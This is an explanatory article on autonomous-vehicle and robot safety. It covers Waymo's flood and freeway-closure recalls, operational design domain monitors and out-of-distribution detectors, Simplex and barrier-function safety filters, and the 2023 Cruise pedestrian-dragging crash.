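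In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated vehicles, counts three problems that Waymo first tried to handle with a quick fix: flooded roads, stopped school buses and freeway construction zones. In each case, he writes, Waymo kept operating, more incidents followed, and it issued a recall only after prominent news stories. He concludes that temporary operating restrictions "are hard to pull off in practice" because they require a company to track hazards across the real world in real time.

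The Atlanta flood supports that conclusion, but his complaint about slow recalls fits this case less well. The flood report lists one event before the recall decision, which Waymo made within four days. Waymo had also closed its San Antonio service by the end of April. But it kept driving in other cities where heavy rain is common, although the cars themselves could not yet handle deep water.

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that Waymo should have excluded stopped school buses from its operational design domain (ODD) as soon as it became clear that the cars were handling them badly, and kept them excluded until the design could handle them. The cars would then avoid stopped school buses as far as possible and shut down safely if they met one. The safe shutdown is essential because restrictions do not keep every car away from the hazard.

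The size of the fleet makes this urgent. Koopman told Business Insider that a company with a hundred cars can no longer ignore events that used to be too rare to matter, a remark repeated in The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*. If one car encounters a dangerous flood once in ten years of service, a hundred cars would encounter ten a year, and the 3,791 cars in the flood recall would encounter about one a day.

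In November, Waymo relied more on forecasts. When a storm flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November, the company paused service at about 11 a.m. By then it had already taken some cars off the road because it had been watching the storm approach, according to its statement in The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. The pause still came too late for some cars. One broke down on a flooded street. Another stopped on Oak Street, where water was spouting from manholes, and *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that it blocked one of the only passable lanes. Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area rides before the next storms arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

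The car on Oak Street stopped at the water's edge, which the car in San Antonio had failed to do, and it caused a traffic jam. A lower threshold for stopping at water will cause more such jams, while a higher one will let more cars drive into floods. Better estimates of water depth would reduce both errors. One stop does not show that Waymo has completed the final remedy. Neither does a pause in service, because parked cars do not encounter floodwater.

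### When the driver chooses the road

Waymo decides where its cars drive, but in a car with driver assistance, the driver often decides where to use the system and may switch it on where its maker never intended it to work.

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the traffic ahead. Tesla's manuals described its steering function as intended for controlled-access highways, which have no crossing traffic, but the software let drivers use it on many other roads. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The highway had junctions with side roads, so it was outside the conditions for which Tesla had designed the system. In 2017, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that makers restrict such systems to the conditions they were built for.

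In March 2019, another Tesla hit a lorry crossing a similar highway in Delray Beach, Florida. The driver, who had switched Autopilot on about ten seconds earlier, also died. The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it linked to overreliance on Autopilot. It also found that Tesla had contributed by failing to limit where drivers could use the system.

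Tesla argued that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides whether the conditions are suitable, which agrees with the division of roles in J3016. The NTSB replied that people predictably come to trust a system that usually works, and then stop watching the road. A warning in a manual does little to prevent this, but a car with a map and a satellite receiver can often identify the type of road it is on. The NTSB's argument is stronger where the road type can be checked easily, though restricting the system by road type would not have prevented every crash the agency investigated. In Mountain View, California, in 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a barrier on a freeway, the type of road Tesla intended the system for, while a game was running on the driver's phone.

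The NTSB can only make recommendations. NHTSA, which can force a recall, opened an investigation of Autopilot in 2021. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and added alerts and driver checks, including some for use off controlled-access highways, but still let drivers use the steering function on those other roads. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It immediately opened a second investigation, into whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it had also crashed.

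In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla partly liable for a death in 2019, when a driver using Autopilot on a two-lane road ran through a T-junction while reaching for a dropped phone. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a person inside. Phil Koopman and the journalist Junko Yoshida report in their newsletter, *Weekly News*, that the driver was allegedly using Autopilot and that the crash is under federal investigation.

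Drivers can switch on Super Cruise, a Level 2 system that General Motors introduced in 2017, only where the car's precise satellite position matches a stored map of approved roads. A camera checks that the driver is looking ahead. When the approved stretch ends, the car prompts the driver to take over and slows to a stop if the driver does not respond. GM began with divided highways and later added other roads to the map.

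A map lock depends on an accurate map and an accurate estimate of the car's position. A road stays on the approved list even if roadworks have changed its lanes since the last survey. The lock also doesn't restrict what the car may meet on an approved road. Ford's BlueCruise, which also works hands-free only on mapped highways, was active in two crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In each, the Ford hit stationary vehicles on a highway at night, and the two crashes killed three people in total. Both cars were on roads where Ford allowed the system to run, so the map lock did not disable it. NHTSA opened an inquiry that April and upgraded it in January 2025.

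## How a vehicle detects that it has left its permitted conditions

A map lock can keep a car on approved roads, but it doesn't detect when heavy snow starts or a road crew closes a lane. A runtime monitor has to detect such changes during the trip. An attribute monitor compares measured conditions, such as rain, light and road type, with the limits in the written operational design domain (ODD). An out-of-distribution detector checks whether the sensor data resemble the data used to train the vehicle's recognition software.

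### Measuring the conditions

The town shuttle's list of limits could serve as the rules for an attribute monitor. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) develops such a list for automated valet parking, in which the driver leaves the car at a drop-off point and it finds a space by itself. The paper starts from a hazard, a collision with a pedestrian whom the car's object detector misses, and works back to the conditions that could cause it.

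| Condition | Measured as | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Millimetres per hour | Light below 2.5, moderate up to 7.7, heavy above that |
| Fog | Visibility in metres | Five bands, from 1,610 or more down to less than 60 |
| Snow | Visibility in kilometres | Light above 1, moderate down to 0.5, heavy below that |
| Speed | Kilometres per hour | Low below 31, medium up to 60, high above that |

During a trip, the monitor finds the band for each measured value and checks whether the ODD permits that band. Engineers can verify such simple rules thoroughly, and Dario and colleagues note that this makes certification possible.

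Setting a separate limit for each condition doesn't rule out dangerous combinations, such as a moderate speed in poor light. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance therefore refined their limits with a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules that software learns from examples, in this case simulated drives. In certain light, one rule puts the car inside its domain only at speeds up to about 44 kilometres per hour. The learned rules still need a human check, because two of them conflict as published. At 60 kilometres per hour in the same light, with no rain and 4 kilometres of visibility, one rule places the car inside the domain and the other outside.

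A correct rule also fails if the vehicle measures its conditions wrongly. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) considers automated trucks that may use motorways and slip roads but not drive in heavy snowfall. The truck has to classify the snowfall correctly, recognise that heavy snowfall is outside its operational design domain (ODD), and then manoeuvre to a safe state. If each step works 98 times in 100 and the failures are independent, the truck responds correctly about 94 of every 100 times it leaves its ODD. If it classifies heavy snow as light, it never starts the later steps and drives on without an alarm.

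Loba and colleagues suggest tracking how often the snowfall detector misses heavy snow. This requires a second source, such as a roadside weather station or a later review of the video, because the truck's own log would record those misses as light snow.

An attribute monitor also can't check a condition that nobody measures. Dario and colleagues tested monitors for software that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The written ODD required clear daylight and no fog or rain, but the picture files contained no weather data. The attribute monitor could check only the aircraft's position and angle, so it would have accepted a picture taken in thick fog.

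### Familiar scenes and permitted scenes

Recognition software generally works best on data like its training examples. It can be wrong while reporting high confidence, so its confidence score is a weak warning. An out-of-distribution detector separately checks whether new data resembles the training data.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews why data stop resembling the training set. The surroundings may change, as when a vision model trained on daytime pictures runs at night. The vehicle may also change, for example when a camera blurs or its mounting starts to vibrate. In other cases the training set was incomplete from the start because some scenes were too dangerous or expensive to record.

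Night driving is an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes but the correct label for each input, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. A pedestrian looks different in the dark but should still be labeled a pedestrian. In a semantic shift, the input contains something new, such as a type of vehicle absent from the training set.

Either kind of shift can happen while a car is still inside its ODD, and a car can leave its ODD without any shift. The table gives four examples, including two traffic-sign examples from Hodge and colleagues.

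| | The scene resembles the training data | The scene does not resemble the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | Ordinary traffic on an approved road | A rare traffic sign that appears in only a few training pictures |
| Outside the ODD | A lane closed for roadworks, with ordinary tarmac and lane markings | A Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for Europe |

An attribute monitor will not react to a rare sign if the road, weather and speed are all within limits. An out-of-distribution detector may not react to a closed lane, because tarmac, markings and even cones are common in training data. The car needs a rule against entering closed lanes and a reliable way to detect them.

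The mismatch can begin with the training data. Dario and colleagues used a set of 12,212 synthetic runway pictures, of which only 7,868, or about 64 percent, fell within the ODD. They removed the rest before training. A detector built from the full set would have treated many forbidden approach angles as familiar.

Familiar input doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Software may fail to learn a sign that was in its training set, yet correctly recognise a pedestrian in weather it has never processed. Dario and colleagues therefore add a third type of monitor, which checks the recognition model's internal values or its output for signs of an error.

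### One detector, step by step

The out-of-distribution detector in the runway test is simple enough to follow in full:

1. Before use, software measures four properties of every training picture: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges.
2. For each property, it fits a curve that describes how the values are spread.
3. Engineers choose a cut-off, such as the most extreme 1 percent of values. This turns each curve into an accepted range.
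4. In operation, the software measures the same four properties in each new picture.
5. If any value is outside its range, the detector raises an alarm and rejects the picture before the recognition model processes it.

The four measurements are the scores, and the ends of the accepted ranges are the thresholds. The invented values below show how a similar detector on a car might respond to two pictures.

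| Property | Accepted range | Thick fog | Overturned lorry on a clear day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.25 to 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Saturation | 0.10 to 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Entropy | 5.5 to 7.8 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| Edges | 0.04 to 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Fog washes out colour and detail, so three of the detector's four values leave their ranges and it raises an alarm. The picture of the overturned lorry passes all four tests, even if no training picture showed one, because the detector measures the picture's overall look, not its content. Detecting unfamiliar content takes a more complex method, usually another learned model, which can also make mistakes.

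Even ordinary pictures trigger some alarms. If the cut-offs exclude the lowest and highest 1 percent of values for each of the four properties, and the properties vary independently, about 8 percent of the training pictures would fail at least one test (1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.078).

### What the runway test found

Dario and colleagues tested the three monitors on 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways that were not in the training set. The recognition model made an error on 20.2 percent of them. Every figure in the table is a percentage of all 2,212 pictures.

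| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute monitor (position and angle) | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Out-of-distribution detector (four picture properties) | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Monitor of the model's internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three together | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Each monitor alone caught only about a fifth of the errors. Together they caught nearly half, because they mostly caught different errors, but they also unnecessarily rejected almost a third of all the pictures. Only about one in four rejections removed an error.

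That count somewhat overstates the attribute monitor's errors. If an aircraft is outside its permitted approach but the model still finds the runway, the count treats the rejection as needless, even though the monitor is meant to reject such pictures.

The researchers then degraded the same pictures with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. The attribute monitor could not help, because the recorded position and angle had not changed. In medium fog, the out-of-distribution detector caught about three-quarters of the model's errors but also needlessly rejected 59 percent of all pictures. Even with the mildest noise, it rejected nearly every picture, including many the model handled correctly.

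Frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, caused the opposite problem. At medium strength, the model was wrong on 39 percent of the pictures, and the detector caught only about one in six of those errors. The blur apparently left the four properties within their usual ranges.

Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for rare, badly degraded pictures, but they conclude that monitors that reject so many good results in normal use are not ready for safety-critical systems. They tested the monitors on synthetic pictures of runways, one at a time, so the rates do not carry over directly to cars.

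### Why most alarms can be false

One way to control false alarms is to decide in advance how many to accept. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build the ODD itself from recorded operating conditions. Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point. A new condition gets a value from each anchor, close to 1 if the two are similar and close to 0 if they are far apart. If *α*<sub>i</sub> is the value from anchor *i*, the overall score is:

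*α* = 1 − (1 − *α*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *α*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *α*<sub>N</sub>)

Suppose the only condition is rain, the anchors are at 0, 2 and 4 millimetres per hour, and each anchor's influence has a width of 1 millimetre per hour. Rain of 3 millimetres per hour scores about 0.85 because it lies between two anchors, while rain of 7 scores about 0.01. With more conditions, the method can also exclude combinations. If the recordings include rainy days and dry nights but no rainy nights, a rainy night can score low even though separate limits on rain and light would allow it.

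To set the threshold, the researchers score ordinary conditions that they kept out of the anchor set. If they accept a 1 percent rate of false exclusions and have 1,000 such conditions, the threshold is close to the tenth-lowest score. The method also forces every known forbidden example below the threshold. The 1 percent rate covers only false exclusions, so it puts no limit on how often the monitor misses a forbidden condition that nobody has recorded.

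Even a 1 percent false alarm rate can produce many false alarms, because ordinary driving is far more common than leaving the ODD. Suppose a fleet drives 10,000 trip segments and leaves its ODD in 10 of them. Its monitor detects 95 percent of real exits (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm in 99 percent of ordinary segments (its specificity).

On average, the monitor detects 9.5 of the 10 exits. It also raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the 9,990 ordinary segments, or about 100 times. Only about 9 percent of the roughly 109 alarms therefore correspond to real exits.

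If every alarm stops a car, about 100 needless stops annoy passengers, block traffic and may cause rear-end crashes. The operator can raise the threshold so that an alarm requires stronger evidence. The middle row of the next table shows this monitor, and the other two rows show what different thresholds might do.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exits missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
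|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 95% | 0.1 | 500 | 2% |
| Medium | 95% | 99% | 0.5 | 100 | 9% |
| High | 80% | 99.9% | 2 | 10 | 44% |

Moving from the medium to the high threshold removes 90 false alarms and quadruples the missed exits. Passengers and staff notice the drop in false alarms within days. The extra misses trigger no alarm, and most may end without a crash, so the operator may not learn of them for a long time. This creates steady pressure to set the threshold too high.

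A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how likely an exit is at the time. If a storm puts 500 of the 10,000 segments outside the ODD, the medium-threshold monitor catches 475, misses 25 and raises about 95 false alarms, so 83 percent of its alarms are now real. An operator could reasonably lower the threshold when forecasters expect floods and raise it again on a dry day.

If a weak alarm only slows the car or calls a remote operator, false alarms cause less disruption, so the detector can use a lower threshold than it could if every alarm stopped the car in a traffic lane.

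### Waiting for more evidence

A car's sensors produce a stream of data, so a monitor can wait for several suspicious readings in a row. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies this idea to software that predicts where nearby road users will go. The monitor compares their real paths with the predictions, and a lasting rise in the errors suggests that the car has entered unfamiliar conditions. Errors also rise and fall during familiar driving, so the method models more than one normal level of error.

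Two measures of such detectors' performance are the delay before a real alarm and the average time between false ones. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes a trade-off in which stricter control of false alarms lengthens the delay. Detection is hardest when the errors vary widely and their normal levels lie close together.

In an invented example, a monitor keeps a score that rises by 0.5 with each unfamiliar reading and falls by 0.5, but never below zero, with each familiar one. At ten readings a second, a score starting from zero takes one second of unfamiliar readings to reach an alarm level of 5, or two seconds if the operator raises that level to 10. A car travelling at 29 metres per second (about 105 kilometres per hour) would cover 29 metres in the first case and 58 in the second before it began to respond. Checking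 predictions adds a further delay, because the monitor can't check a forecast for three seconds ahead until those three seconds have passed.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, by the trade journalist Parks, reports that Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones 13 times the following spring. Waymo's own account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

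The first six events happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars did not recognise signs marking the entry ramps as closed and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 20 April, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events. It restricted freeway driving until the company had measures in place to improve how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. Parks reports that this restriction applied to Phoenix. The recall report does not give the date Waymo lifted it.

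On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes where crews were working. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the root causes. Passengers lost freeway trips in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami (Roy and Gomes, 2026, *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes*).

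In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), passenger Elliot Slade describes what seems to be such a failure during a ride on Highway 101 in May. He says the car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away". Speeding up would make sense if the software had classified the closed lane as open and empty.

Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall covered all 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems able to drive on freeways without a person, and Waymo estimated that every one had the defect. This recall came about a month after the flood recall.

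Waymo left the cause field blank in this report, as it did in the flood report, but wrote in the description of the defect that the software failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The report does not break down the seven Bay Area events by cause.

The choice of monitor depends on why the car enters a closed lane. If the software doesn't recognise the closure, an attribute monitor that uses the same recognition result will also classify the lane as open. A separate source, such as a second detection method or a list of closures, could reveal the mistake. But if the software recognises the cones and steers between them to avoid something else, better detection alone won't keep the car out. Waymo would have to change how the software ranks the two dangers.

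Waymo's remedy addressed both causes. The new software is meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them properly against other hazards, and slow the car when it detects that it may be in one. False alarms do little harm when the car only slows down, so the alarm threshold can be set low. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned zones in advance and let remote staff do more to help a car that enters one.

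The company began updating the cars on 16 June and resuming freeway operations on 25 June. By 29 June, it had updated every car able to drive without a person. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that public rides restarted in Phoenix on 29 July, with the other cities to follow.

Waymo called the problem "an area of improvement" and its May restriction voluntary, in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026). It stopped freeway driving within a day of the Bay Area events, but a month after the Phoenix events, which had already shown that the cars could miss a closure.

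### Closures that move faster than maps

The Phoenix zones were planned, so a complete and current list of closures could have kept the cars off those ramps. Such a list helps less once work begins, because a crew may start early, finish late or move its cones along the road. If an operator updates its closure data every 15 minutes, a car at 105 kilometres per hour can travel 26 kilometres between updates, so its own sensors have to detect any changes made in that time.

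They also have to detect the closure early. With a reaction time of half a second and moderate braking at 3 metres per second squared, the same car needs about 155 metres to stop. If the monitor waits two seconds for more evidence, the stopping distance rises to about 213 metres.

Some road closures are not on any list. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers held back traffic on Interstate 280 near San Francisco while others cleared debris. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes how a driverless Waymo car edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers closed the gap, and the car returned to the stopped lane. The police cars were the only barrier, so there were no cones or closure signs to recognise. Waymo's June software included a better response to emergency vehicles, but according to the recall report,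 it applies when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone.

California's freeway ban, described earlier, came five days later. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard". Reports differ on what prompted the order. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) attributes it to the encounter with the police, while *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (CBS News) attributes it to cars driving through construction zones. The police encounter alone would not show that the June remedy had failed, because recognising a line of patrol cars is a different task from recognising a row of cones.

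A fleet can shorten the delay by sharing what its cars detect. When one car recognises a new closure, the operator can remove that stretch from every car's map within minutes. But a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one sends no report, so the next car gets no warning. Waymo recorded five entries in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. If any of those cars met the same closure, a call from a passenger, a road worker or the police might have been the fastest way to protect the cars behind.

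## How a robot is stopped or overridden at a limit

When a car detects that it is in a closed lane, the software that steered it there may not be the best choice for getting it out. Many designs therefore use a separate controller or filter for the response, one simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

In runtime assurance, a complex controller normally runs the robot, and a simpler, trusted safety controller takes over when a monitor predicts a breach. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture from the 1990s, in which a decision module switches between the two controllers. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that engineers certify the safety controller and the decision module in advance. The complex controller can then be a neural network that nobody could fully verify.

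Aircraft already work this way. The Boeing 777 runs a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, which keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design, according to *Certified Control* (2021). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that stops fighter jets from flying into the ground. Its safety controller performs a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. The equivalent for a factory arm is one of the stop categories described earlier.

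The decision module has to switch to the safety controller while that controller can still keep the robot within its limits. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a test that the module can run at every control interval. The module calculates what would happen if the complex controller acted for one more interval and the safety controller acted from then on. If the robot would stay within its limits, the module accepts the complex controller's command. Otherwise, it switches immediately.

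Suppose a warehouse robot is 1.1 metres from a wall and driving towards it at 1.6 metres per second. It can brake at 2 metres per second squared, but its complex controller keeps commanding it to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. The decision module runs every 0.1 seconds. After one more interval, the robot would be moving at 1.7 metres per second with 0.94 metres left. It would need 0.72 metres to stop, so the module accepts the command. If the robot accelerated for a second interval, it would need 0.81 metres to stop and have only 0.76. The module therefore brakes the robot while it is still moving at 1.7 metres per second, and it stops about 21 centimetres from the wall.

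This calculation is easy for one robot and one wall, but much harder for a drone in gusty wind. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares several designs for the switching rule. Rules that engineers work out in advance need little computing power, but their guarantees are only as accurate as the model behind them. Other designs check each manoeuvre during operation and use a stored safe manoeuvre if the calculation takes too long.

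Simplex protects only against faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module run correctly. If all three share a processor, one crash can disable them together, just as one crash can disable both an autopilot and a geofence that runs on the same computer.

### The highest speed that still allows a stop

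For a robot driving towards a wall, the safety controller can simply apply the brakes. The question is then how fast the robot may go. With a distance *d* to the wall and a braking deceleration *a*, the highest safe speed is:

*v* = √(2*ad*)

At 1 metre from the wall, with braking of 2 metres per second squared, the highest speed from which the robot can stop in time is √(2 × 2 × 1) = 2.0 metres per second.

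The formula assumes that the brakes act instantly. If 0.2 seconds pass before they do, the robot covers 0.2*v* at full speed first, and the two distances together must not exceed 1 metre:

0.2*v* + *v*² ÷ 4 = 1

The highest safe speed falls to about 1.64 metres per second. At that speed, the robot travels a third of the available distance before it starts to slow down.

### Filters that correct each command

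A Simplex system replaces the complex controller's command completely. A safety filter instead changes each command as little as possible, so that the robot can continue its task and always stop in time.

Many filters use a control barrier function, which is a number, *h*, that measures how much room the robot has left. It is positive inside the limit, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter allows only commands that satisfy this condition:

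rate of change of *h* ≥ −*αh*

Here *α* is a positive constant the designer chooses. The condition lowers the speed at which the robot may approach the limit as it gets closer, down to zero at the edge. If *α* is 1 per second, *h* may shrink by at most 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre, and by at most 10 centimetres per second when it is 10 centimetres. A robot that starts inside the limit and always satisfies the condition therefore never crosses the limit.

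If *h* were simply the distance to the wall, the filter would work only for a robot that could change speed instantly. Designers can include braking by subtracting the stopping distance:

*h* = *d* − *v*² ÷ 2*a*

Now *h* is at least zero only while the robot can still stop before the wall. With this *h*, the barrier condition limits the robot's acceleration towards the wall to at most *a*(*αh*/*v* − 1). The table shows this limit for the same robot, 1 metre from the wall, with *α* at 1 per second and no delay.

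| Speed | Stopping distance | *h* | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.06 m | 0.94 m | Speeding up by at most 1.75 m/s² |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.75 m | Braking at 0.5 m/s² or harder |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.56 m | 0.44 m | Braking at 1.4 m/s² or harder |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.00 m | 0 m | Full braking only |

If the main controller commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared while the robot is moving at 0.5 metres per second, the filter passes the command unchanged. If the robot is moving at 1.0 metre per second, the filter replaces the command with gentle braking, the closest command allowed. A larger *α* would let the robot keep its speed for longer and brake harder at the end.

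The guarantee depends on the stored value of *a*. Suppose the filter uses 2 metres per second squared, but a heavy load or a wet floor has reduced the actual deceleration to 1.5. With the 0.2-second delay, the filter allows 1.64 metres per second at 1 metre from the wall, but the robot can stop in time only from 1.46 or less. If it brakes from 1.64, it hits the wall at about 0.8 metres per second.

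The error doesn't show beforehand, because the filter still calculates that *h* is zero or more and on most trips the robot never needs its full braking. The mathematics is still correct, but it describes a robot with better brakes. Storing a value of 1.5 would restore the guarantee, but the robot would have to move more slowly on every approach.

### Tests on robots with learned controllers

Filters are especially useful for robots run by vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models learn from recorded demonstrations, and the arm isn't guaranteed to avoid an object that didn't appear in them.

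Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, added a filter to one of these models without retraining it. Depth sensors build a map of occupied space around the arm, and software calculates *h* for every point in the free space, starting from zero at each obstacle's surface. The filter then applies the barrier condition to hundreds of points spread over the arm and anything it is holding.

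The team tested the filter in 1,600 simulated runs of tabletop tasks among obstacles.

| | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| Earlier filter, gripper only | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| New filter, whole arm and held object | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

The new filter caused far fewer collisions than the earlier one, but the arm completed about the same number of tasks safely. In some runs, the filter pushed the arm off its path, and the model then tried to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching. Removing the part of the filter that protects the held object made a large difference, leaving only 76.7 percent of runs free of collisions.

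The filter also ran on a real arm that put a banana into a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. The arm avoided them and completed the task twice in one continuous trial. This shows that the sensors and calculations can keep up on real hardware, but the test is too small to give a collision rate. The filter can't protect against an obstacle that no sensor detects. It can also fail with a fast obstacle, because the map lags or the arm can't move away quickly enough.

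In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) tested a filter that needs less computing power. It encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids and the hazard in a sixth, which it moves by tracking the hazard on camera. In simulation, the filter reduced the share of runs in which the arm disturbed the hazard from 65.62 to 27.27 percent. A real arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The arm finished its task in 11 of the runs with the filter and 13 of those without it.

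The filter's mathematical guarantee against collisions assumes a stationary hazard, exact measurements and continuous control. The real system has none of these, so Agarwal presents the reduction in collisions as a test result rather than a mathematical certainty.

This filter can fail silently when no command satisfies all the barrier conditions at once, for instance when a hazard is too close on two sides. The software then records the event and carries out the model's original command, so the arm loses protection when it has the least room. Braking would be a safer default, although a moving hazard could still hit a stationary arm.

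The other failure happened in 6 of 624 simulated runs. The software that names the hazard chose a plausible but wrong phrase, so the filter guarded the wrong object. The filter's calculations would have been correct for that object. The mistake could not be detected from the overall collision rate, which did not change.

### When a car has to stop

A robot arm or a warehouse robot can usually stop where it is. A car that can't continue its trip has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state, and it may have several ways to get there. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, graded its cars' responses to internal faults by how much driving ability remained.

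| Level | What still works | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything needed for driving | Finish the shift, then go for service |
| 2 | Driving, within stricter limits | Finish the trip and return to the depot |
| 3 | Driving, with reduced performance | Pull over at a safe place beside the road |
| 4 | Mainly the backup driving system | Slow down gradually and steer clear of places such as junctions |
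| 5 | Only the backup system | Stop quickly in the lane |

Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, but the car has to drive farther with a fault than if it stopped in its lane. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes at 3 metres per second squared stops within 38 metres. If the nearest safe place is 200 metres ahead, the car has to steer and watch for cyclists for more than five times that distance. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, write that designers have to make this choice early, because a car that must keep driving after a fault may need different backup equipment from one that only has to stop.

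A car can also request remote help. A person looking through its cameras may recognise a situation that the software has misread, but connecting takes time, and the car must be able to operate safely until someone answers.

None of these responses is safe everywhere. A stopped car may be hit from behind, and one that stops across a junction may block a fire engine. The delivery robot in Miami stopped on a railway crossing, and the Waymo car in Atlanta entered floodwater because it was trying to pull over. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a minimal risk condition, despite its name, does not have to be the state with the least risk. The standard requires only a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash.

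### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., a Cruise car with nobody inside was crossing Market Street in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. A pedestrian had walked into the crosswalk ahead against the signal and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed what followed in an analysis that Cruise (2024) commissioned and later filed with California's utilities commission.

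| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer away. |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 miles per hour, and its left front wheel then runs over her. |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath. |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel rotation triggers another stop. |
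| 8.8 | It comes to rest. |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour, and she suffered severe injuries.

The car's software was designed to respond to a collision according to the point of impact. A frontal collision with a person would have led to an emergency stop. The software located the impact from the last tracked position of the object the car had hit. That position was wrong because the pedestrian was lying close to the bumper, where the car's laser scanners could detect only her raised leg. The software classified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over.

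A second error then caused the car to move. It was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover is supposed to end, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software calculated that the car still had to move.

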